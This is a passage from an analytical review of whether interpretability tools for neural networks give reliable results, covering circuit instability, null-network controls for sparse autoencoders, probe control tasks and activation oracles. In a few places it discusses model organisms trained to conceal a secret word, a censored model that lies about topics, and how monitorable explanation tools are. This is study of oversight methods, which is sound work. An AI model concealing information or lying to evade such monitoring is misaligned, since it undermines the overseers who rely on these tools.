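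Changing the settings could have a larger effect than changing the data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the data held fixed. Two of the resulting Greater-Than circuits had errors of 19% and 20% but an overlap of 0.086. They had 28 and 10 edges, so the overlap could not have been higher than 0.36, but they shared only three edges. The pruning threshold alone can matter a great deal. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned one set of scores in nine ways and found average overlaps of 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 on Llama-3.2-1B. (Parekh deliberately chose thresholds that remove different parts of the graph, which lowers the overlap.)

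The circuits are still far from arbitrary. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for the Greater-Than task on GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, and the most common edge appeared in 91.5% of them.

### One behavior, 15,840 analyses

Two analysts might choose different edges and still explain the network the same way. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether competent analysts using the same tool would file the same account under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

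The study covers indirect object identification on GPT-2 small. Mahale varied the discovery method, type of ablation, type of corruption, evaluation metric, threshold, prompt wording and random sample of prompts, taking every option from a published implementation. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. Only 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the preset threshold rule.

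A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim with two parts: whether early, middle or late layers dominate, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims:

flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*(*c*)·[*n*(*c*) − 1] / [*N*·(*N* − 1)]

Here *n*(*c*) is the number of specifications that give claim *c*, and *N* is the total number of specifications. The flip rate was 73.2%, and with nine possible claims it can't be much higher than 89%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of specifications, was that the behavior depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers.

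The median overlap between two circuits was just 4%, but a low overlap can reflect a difference in size, since the circuits have between 10 and 10,000 edges. By Mahale's counts, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of pairs, so the overlap in those pairs can't exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

Size also accounts for much of the disagreement between claims:

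| Held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the claim | 27.1% |

Of the analysts' choices, the metric has the largest effect on the claim drawn from a circuit but almost no effect on the circuit's size. When Mahale decomposed the variance of size (on a logarithmic scale), 78.8% came from the particular pairing of ablation and corruption and only 0.7% from the metric. A circuit can double in size and still count as "distributed", while two circuits of ten edges each can lead to opposite claims if one lies in the early layers and the other in the late layers. A regulator who standardized whatever drives size could therefore leave most of the disagreement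 about claims in place.

However, this comparison may slightly understate the effect of the pairing, because the table fixes ablation and corruption one at a time, which leaves the other free to change the size. Fixing both might lower the flip rate by more than the two or three percentage points from fixing either alone.

The 27.1% also averages over small and large circuits, which have very different flip rates. If the claim still includes the size class, the flip rate at fixed size is nearly the same, 27.5%, and Mahale breaks this figure down by size. The results imply a flip rate of 45% for circuits of up to 2,000 edges. The rate is zero for circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, probably because circuits that large include most of the network's components and so look alike.

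Mahale also drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the discovered circuits. When size was held fixed, the discovered circuits gave more consistent claims, with a flip rate of 0.2746 against 0.4230 for the random ones, so discovery does pick up something about the network. When all sizes were pooled, the random circuits looked more consistent, with a flip rate of 67.7%. The advantage of discovery comes entirely from circuits of up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random circuits are more consistent because their edges are spread evenly over the network and almost always lead to the same claim, which is highly reliable but contains no information about the behavior.

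All these figures come from one network and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on another language model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The threshold rule also discarded 52.3% of the specifications. It removed 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit, and 77.9% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, 52% of the remaining specifications use comprehensiveness, up from the planned 25%, and a more balanced set could have a different flip rate.

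### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. It distinguishes four ways an interpretability result can fail, and circuit studies provide examples of each.

One failure is estimation error, where the result changes with the data sample or the random seed. Better procedures can reduce it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) combines results over 1,000 random deletions, and on image classifiers its circuits from different seeds overlapped by more than 0.95 even for the least stable of 100 classes. Another failure is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. The Llama circuits that were wrong on most inputs may be an example, if no circuit of that size could have done better.

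Analyses can also disagree because what they measure doesn't match what they claim. Some of the disagreement in Mahale's grid seems to have this cause. If one analyst tests whether a circuit works alone and another tests whether the network needs it, they can get different answers without either making an error, but their results appear to contradict each other when both report them as "the circuit".

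The remaining failure is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its one input, X, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher removes either component by setting it to 0, the output is still correct because the other is enough. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} therefore all reproduce the network's output perfectly. Testing more inputs can't separate them, and preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}.

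A different experiment can distinguish these circuits. Suppose the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0, so {B} is wrong. The same test on B rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose all the alternative paths.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternative explanations of a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms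 or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by harmless edges, which would inflate the count. But even the sparsest circuits gave more than one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer explanations. Nobody can search a language model this way, so the number of explanations there is unknown.

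A complete search involves no sampling, and there is only one network, so the spread among these explanations cannot come from noise in the tool or differences between networks. A variance decomposition has no separate component for this spread and would attribute it to whichever setting happened to determine which explanation was chosen. For the same reason, unstable circuits in a language model do not prove non-identifiability, since they could also come from estimation error that more data would remove.

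### Different circuits or different computations?

Different circuits might also be interchangeable versions of one computation, which would make the differences between them matter much less. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue for this interpretation. They gave five Pythia language models sequences such as A B C D … A B C, which the network should continue with D. They built the sequences from words in one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. Three draws of inputs per condition gave 75 circuits across the five models. In the largest network, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three circuits from the same band.

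In the four larger networks, however, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover essentially all of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges found in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions almost as much as in their own, so they were not specialized for rare or common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to use two rules that rely on different components, and their tests correctly detected the difference.

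Mahale's functional test is evidence against this reading. Two of the GPT-2 circuits were either both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.015. The circuits had similar accuracy but did not get the same examples right, and Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. At the low end, the circuits were right on only 51% of examples, so they barely perform the task and can hardly be versions of the same successful computation. At the high end, accuracy was 95% and two circuits agreed on 92% of examples. A low kappa there shows only that the circuits made their few mistakes on different examples, which could happen even if both contained the same core mechanism.

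The agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues found is no more decisive. In their four larger networks, two circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, so circuits with unrelated mistakes would have agreed on about 79% to 92%. The shared core is much better evidence that the circuits work alike. Both studies could also be right about their own circuits, since Mahale varied the method, the ablation and the metric, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the inputs.

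How much the exact edges matter depends on what the circuit is used for. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build vectors that change a network's behavior. Circuits found from two samples of examples had an edge overlap of 0.77 on one task and 0.58 on another, but their vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 and changed the behavior by nearly the same amount. Each vector averages over many parts of the circuit, so a few different edges hardly affect it. A claim that the behavior depends on early rather than late layers involves no such averaging, so different edges could change it.

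## Would the tool give the same result without the trained network?

A finding can repeat across seeds, texts and settings and still owe nothing to what the network has learned. To check for this, researchers remove one ingredient of the measurement, leave the rest as it was, and see whether the score falls. The controls differ in what they remove:

| Removed | Typical control | Explanation it rules out if the score falls |
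|---|---|---|
| The network's learned weights | Run the tool on the same architecture with random weights | The score comes from the input or the architecture |
| The tool's training | Fix part of the tool at random values | A tool of this size scores well without learning anything |
| The meaning of the labels | Train the probe on arbitrary labels | The probe can fit any labels |
| Access to the activations | Give the tool only the input text, or another network's activations | The answer comes from the text or from the tool's own training |

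If the score stays high, the explanation in the last column remains possible, though the control has not proved it.

### Without the network's learned weights

Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of check widely known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradients as it works backward, hardly did, even though the network could no longer classify anything. Much of what those maps showed must therefore have come from the image and the architecture.

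Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to SAEs. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained network with four altered versions:

- *All weights random:* Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the mean and variance of the trained one.
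- *Random except for the embeddings:* the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output stay trained.
- *Step 0:* the network as it was before training began.
- *Noise embeddings:* the network stays trained, but every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so the input no longer identifies the token.

They trained TopK SAEs on all five versions, and a language model described 100 latents from each SAE. The main score was fuzzing, the test with marked words. On the largest network, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped across layers, while noise embeddings scored near chance. Reconstruction quality followed broadly the same pattern. With 100 latents per SAE, they could have missed a small advantage for the trained network. If fuzzing scores vary between latents about as much as van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores did, each average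 has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.015.

The random networks probably score well because they still distinguish tokens. A token's random embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, and the layers above preserve much of the information about which token it was. An SAE can then find a latent for the word "river", and the description "the word river" predicts the latent's activity almost perfectly.

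Heap and colleagues tested for such latents by measuring token entropy. If *p*(*v*) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *v*, then

token entropy = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*)

The entropy is 0 for a latent that is active on only one token and 3 bits for one whose activation is spread evenly over eight. It does distinguish the trained network from the random ones, but only together with the fuzzing score:

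| Network | Fuzzing score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises with depth |
| Random weights | High | Low |
| Trained, with noise embeddings | Near chance | High |

High entropy alone does not indicate that a latent represents an abstract concept, because latents that respond to noise also have high entropy. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary.

Two earlier studies found clear differences between trained and random networks. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell them apart in single-layer transformers by their automated interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues also found that random versions of their smallest network scored fairly low, and that the gap between trained and random versions was narrower for their largest. But the SAEs grew with the networks, from 32,768 latents for the smallest to 262,144 for the largest,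 because each had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. A larger SAE has room for latents that respond to rarer tokens, so the gap may have narrowed because the SAE was larger.

Chess is the other exception. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare features tend to match meaningful concepts in language, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Another likely reason is that no single token contains a fact such as "there is a knight on f3", so a network has to compute it from the whole sequence of moves.

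### Is a high score on a random network an error?

Suppose an input vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of many features, only a few of them active at once, and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. A random layer that multiplies the input by a matrix *W* produces

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The same features are active as before, but along new directions. An SAE that recovers *z* from the random layer's output is therefore working correctly, and its latents can be described accurately. Heap and colleagues make this argument for a single matrix. In small experiments, they also found signs that a random network with nonlinear steps can make its input sparser. They leave open which of the two effects explains the Pythia results.

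A high score is not evidence of learned computation, and equal scores from trained and random networks don't prove that training added nothing. In Pythia's later layers, the trained network's latents respond to a wider range of tokens than the random network's, but both sets are about equally easy to describe. Subtracting the random network's score would therefore put the learned contribution near zero, even though the two sets of latents are quite different. Subtraction works only if training adds to the structure already in the input rather than replacing it with something equally easy to describe.

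### Without the tool's training

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Each of their three baselines limits what training can change in the encoder or the decoder's directions. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | What training can change | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
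|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and directions within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | The encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | The activation thresholds and the decoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarize their results as 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs in automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 in sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 in causal editing. These comparisons don't all use the same baseline. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which is far behind trained SAEs in causal editing. The editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is 0.06 behind them in probing.

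Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of interpretability and probing scores, because both depend on when latents are active, and the encoder that determines this was fully trained. Consistent with this, Chanin found that shuffling the decoder left these scores almost unchanged. Freezing the encoder is a better test, and there training made a clear difference. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5, while the trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90. Probing accuracy with the frozen encoder was 0.638, still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by accident.

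RAVEL scores should be measured from 0.5, because an edit that does nothing fails completely at changing the intended fact and succeeds completely at leaving the others alone, which averages to 0.5. The frozen decoder's gain over that score is only a quarter of the trained SAE's. On the two other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B, nearly every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The baselines may match the trained SAEs there only because no SAE allowed effective edits.

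The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive baseline, but its directions can move a long way from their random start. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start *r* can be written as

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *u* is any direction at right angles to *r*. Training is free to choose *u*, so *d* can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent. This rules out an exact match, but partial alignment may be enough for editing.

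Their own results with tighter limits support this reading. The RAVEL score falls from 0.728 to 0.712 to 0.681 as the minimum cosine rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95, and it is 0.562 when the same kind of random directions are fixed. Sparse probing shows no such trend, which is expected because its score doesn't use the directions.

Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per metric between trained SAEs and baselines, across three layers and two SAE architectures. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing, even with only three seeds each, so "match" is too strong a word for the overall result. The practical advice to train the baselines alongside any new SAE and report the gap for each metric still holds. They present their work as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general. Nobody appears to have published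 a direct reply by early December 2026.

Another test of SAEs used artificial activations, each made by adding up a few of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. Three of the four architectures explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

Some features were active in about one vector in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without the rest, which makes a high explained variance less surprising. Unequal frequencies are not the whole explanation, though. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200, with an explained variance of about 0.67.

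### Without the meaning of the labels

A probe can be accurate because the activations represent a property or because the probe is flexible enough to memorize the answers. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to tell the two apart. In a control task for parts of speech, every word gets one arbitrary label, which it keeps wherever it appears. "River" might always be class 7 and "lake" class 2. Nothing in the language links these labels to the words, so a probe can succeed only by learning each word's label separately. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

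selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

An invented example shows why accuracy alone can mislead:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Large nonlinear | 96% | 92% | 4 points |

The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate, but it does almost as well on arbitrary labels, so the linear probe's result is better evidence that the activations organize words by part of speech. Noël applied a similar idea to evaluation awareness, using randomly reversed directions.

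Selectivity can't show that the network learned the property, because the organization might already exist in the input. Running the tool on the same network with random weights controls for this.

The control task also needs a suitable comparison, as *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The researchers predicted properties of concepts, such as those that people list for "dog", from a language model's word embeddings. Then they shuffled the properties between concepts and repeated the analysis. They describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but the shuffled score was 0.10 and the real score 0.25 on one standard dataset, and 0.30 and 0.74 on another.

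The scores are closer when each is divided by the highest score the method can reach on the same labels. On the first dataset, the real properties reach 93% of their maximum of 0.27, and the shuffled ones reach 77% of their maximum of 0.13. The method therefore probably gives higher scores to labels with more statistical structure. The raw scores still differ, though, which suggests that the embeddings do contain information about the real properties.

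Abdelhalim and colleagues also replaced only the category labels, such as the label "animal" on "dog", with random ones, and the score fell from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. But most of the other properties stayed correct, so one would expect a small drop whether or not the method is sensitive to meaning.

### Without the activations

Tools that describe activations in words are language models themselves, so their answers may also draw on their own training. Suppose a network reads "Japan" and such a tool correctly names the yen. The tool may have found the currency in the activations, or it may have recovered only the word "Japan" and supplied the yen from its own training.

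In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on questions of this kind. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the verbalizer without further training, while LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations.

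| Average accuracy | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations gave no advantage, so these questions can't show whether a verbalizer reports anything beyond the input. The next experiment used a separate model trained to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. Answers based on the reconstruction matched or beat LIT's on four of the six kinds of question and came within eight percentage points on the other two. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text, although the experiment doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

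To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies, and trained only the network under study on their biographies. Both verbalizers then scored zero on every question. In another version, the attributes were real and matched the names, so a person's name hinted at their country. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but only 3% after Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes between people and trained the network on the new pairings.

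Li and colleagues ran the reverse test, which is more informative. They trained the verbalizer on made-up biographies and compared a network that had also learned them with one that had not. LIT's average accuracy over the six attributes was 24% with the network that had learned the facts and 27% with the other. Patchscopes averaged 35% and 37%. Guessing explains part of these figures, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but a tool that read the facts from the network should have been less accurate on the network that lacked them.

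The informed network's activations may also have contained little information for the verbalizers to extract, since a linear probe on them was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

### Swapped networks and swapped tools

A stricter test keeps the words the same but changes the network's internal state. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) wrote 25 pairs of problems, with one version complete and the other missing a necessary quantity. They collected 54 neutral phrases from the network's reasoning that fit both versions. An activation oracle then used the activations for each phrase to classify the problem as complete or incomplete. It gave both versions the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

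They also ran the oracle with no activations, on topics that the Chinese network under study refuses to discuss or lies about. It sometimes revealed more than it did with activations. The oracle started as a copy of that network, and its training seems to have partly undone the censorship, so its answers were not evidence of what the censored network was representing.

Part of the oracles' poor record comes from how researchers scored them. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that some oracles answer "No" to almost any yes-or-no question. On a test for whether a user's opinion had influenced the network's answer, one such oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but an AUROC of 0.83 when the researchers compared its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Identical classifications in the missing-information test could also hide a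 difference in probability. But a fixed "No" can't explain those classifications, because the oracle reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems.

Some swapped-network tests do show that tools read the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used model organisms, which are networks trained to have a known behavior. Each of four base models had three organisms, and each organism concealed a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). Part of the prompt was identical for all three. On this shared text, natural language autoencoders named the network's own word in 12% to 25% of their explanations and another organism's word in at most 2.8%.

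The input was the same, so it can't explain this difference. A general bias in the verbalizer can't explain it either, because it would favor the same word for all three organisms. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does a similar check with a grid of organisms and words, counting every mention of another organism's word as a false positive.

Jakkli and colleagues also report a success. They added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to a network's activations, too little to change its text noticeably. The oracle detected the change, while a language model that read only the text did not.

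The tool may have succeeded in some cases and failed in others because of what it had to find. Training a network to hide a single word can leave a trace in its activations on almost any text, while a fact about one of many invented people may appear only weakly and in certain places. Success on secret words is therefore limited evidence that a tool can read subtler information.

Researchers can also keep the network fixed and change the tool. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) does this with networks that give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original network's activations, before it had a secret word, recovered the exact word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a network with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a network with the same secret word.

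Unexpectedly, the closest match between oracle and network did not work best. Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so the information had reached them but was missing from their answers. Perhaps an oracle learns to ignore whatever is present in all its training examples. An oracle may therefore fail to mention a concept because of its own training, and a second oracle with different training is a useful check.

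Even a tool that reads the activations may get the details wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a language model a true account of a conversation along with fluent false ones that changed one or two claims. The model had to rank them using the autoencoder's explanation. Because the wording of an account can give it away, Denamganaï also measured a floor by shuffling the explanations between conversations. The result is the share of the possible improvement over this floor:

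gain = (score − floor) / (perfect score − floor)

If the floor were 0.40 and the score 0.55 out of 1, for example, the gain would be 25%. The real explanations gave a gain of 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% for the full transcript. Explanations were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% on Qwen. So the explanations depend on the activations, but they preserve the topic far better than the particular claims.

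The usual reconstruction score can't detect this problem, as Denamganaï shows with a thought experiment. If the verbalizer consistently wrote "cat" for "dog" and the reconstructor reversed the swap, the reconstruction would be just as good, but the explanations would mislead every reader. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that training for reconstruction makes explanations more useful for predicting a network's behavior but also adds more unsupported details.

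### A ladder of nulls

For tools that do read the activations, the remaining question is which part of the network's training the score depends on. Random weights remove all of it at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a range of null networks, which can be arranged from the one that removes the most to the one that removes the least:

| Null network | What stays learned | Question it answers |
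|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Nothing | Does the score depend on training at all? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The token vectors | Does it depend on more than the token vectors? |
| One layer reset | All the other layers | Does it depend on what this layer learned? |
| Early checkpoint | Whatever the network learned by then | Does it depend on later training? |

Another control is to randomly rotate the activations, which removes any special role for individual neurons but preserves all distances and angles. A standard linear probe works equally well after a rotation, so this control is useful only for testing claims about single neurons.

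Each null has side effects. Resetting one layer sends unfamiliar activations to all the layers above it, so a lower score there may reflect general damage. "Random weights" can also mean different things. Heap and colleagues found that random networks matching the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained network more than the step-0 (untrained) versions did, possibly because training changes the scale of the weights.

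To turn a null into a hypothesis test, the researcher creates *B* null networks and repeats the whole analysis on each, including any training of the tool. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of nulls that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

If the trained network beats all of 20 nulls, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one null matches it, p is 2/21, or 0.095.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to linear probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the random networks. This is plausible because the probes read an average over all tokens. Even with random vectors, that average carries information about which words appeared, and words like "awful" are strong clues to whether a review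 is positive. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only at the middle layers.

The choice of null matters most in the third test, which used Pythia-160m's representations of place names to predict where the places are. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Adding random layers on top of them reduced this to 38% by the last layer, and the trained network's final layers did significantly better than that. Because this null kept the trained embeddings, the test measures only the effect of training on the layers after them. Training also produced part of the 45%, and a null with random embeddings would have included that part in the measured effect.

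A small effect can have a small p-value. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the nulls, but the standard deviation measures only how much the random networks' scores differ from one another. If those scores barely differ, even a tiny improvement is highly significant. Researchers should therefore also report the difference in the score itself.

Testing many layers also requires more null networks. With 12 layers, the simplest correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0042, and reaching that threshold requires at least 239 null networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with each null network's best layer avoids this, because it is a single test and selects the best layer the same way for every network.

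Probes train quickly enough to run hundreds of nulls, but SAEs don't. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so 20 nulls would take ten days for a single layer. With three nulls, p can't be lower than 0.25, but a researcher can still report how far the trained network's score is above each null's score.

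## Can one tool compare different networks fairly?

A null network shows what a tool scores without any learned computation. This floor can differ between two trained networks, so researchers who compare them need to know it for each one. The ceiling, or the highest score any explanation could reach, can also differ. A score of 0.8 can therefore fall at a different point between the floor and the ceiling on each network, even if the tool and the grading are the same.

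### A floor for each network

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured the floor of a test that relies on human judgment. In the original version, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly activate one unit of an image classifier, next to images that barely activate it. Participants then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of square patches.

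Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These contain almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%. Instead, accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants could still learn from the images that barely activate the unit. If those images show corn, the unit is not a corn detector, so a participant can reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the unit does respond to.

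Which network comes out ahead depends on how one corrects for the floor:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Measured floor | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy minus floor | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share of the room above the floor | 0.575 | 0.569 |

Colin and colleagues subtract the floor, report 23 and 27, and conclude that the ranking reverses. The last row also divides the difference by the gap between the floor and a perfect score, as Denamganaï's gain does, and the two networks are almost tied by this measure. This correction is right if participants either understand the unit and always choose correctly, or score at the floor.

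The reversal is also statistically uncertain. ViT-B/32's lead of 3.4 points has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the two floors, and the error in the original scores adds to that. The difference between the floors is 6.4 points, more than four standard errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the original scores aren't comparable, but weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable network.

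### Six vision transformers on one scale

For their own comparison, Colin and colleagues designed a task with no wrong answer to eliminate. They used the same recipe to train an SAE on the last layer of each of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

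The researchers used a fixed set of 559 images and took the three latents that mattered most to each network's classification of each image. Participants saw photographs that activate a latent, with heatmaps showing where it is active, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. In a separate experiment, participants described latents in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

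The score for a click, called localizability, depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and *m* the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. The score is

- 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise

A click on a pixel of average activity therefore scores 0.5 on every network, and Colin and colleagues call this chance. But a click at a random place has an expected score of

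0.25*m* + 0.75(1 − *m*) = 0.75 − 0.5*m*

which is 0.5 only if half the pixels are below the mean. For a latent that is active in one small spot, *m* might be 0.8, and random clicks would average 0.35. The floor still varies, and it is lowest for networks with the most focused latents. Those networks scored highest in the study, so correcting for this would probably widen the gaps. People don't click at random, though. Someone who always clicks on the main object may do fairly well without understanding the latent, so the control with uninformative images would be useful here too.

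The table shows the median scores and two measures of each network's SAE. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

| Network | Localizability | Same clicks, other heatmap method | Agreement | Variance explained by SAE | Latents matched in a second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.519 | 0.72 | 80% |
| ViT-S | 0.803 | 0.692 | 0.493 | 0.71 | 65% |
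| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.440 | 0.73 | 50% |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 | 0.458 | 0.82 | 51% |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.443 | 0.90 | 77% |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.433 | 0.80 | 84% |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, but the size of the gap depends on the heatmap method. Rescoring the same clicks with another method cut ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model from 0.063 to 0.014 and moved ViT-S from second place to fourth. Agreement is better evidence, because it is calculated without heatmaps and both supervised networks lead clearly on it. But ViT-B is the only supervised network of its size in the study, so the gap could come from something about ViT-B other than supervision.

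They also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs, but six networks are too few to establish this. Performance at segmenting images had a rank correlation of −0.77 with how well people's descriptions fitted the latents. This is not statistically significant, but it is stronger than a correlation of 0.71 that they count in favor of another conclusion.

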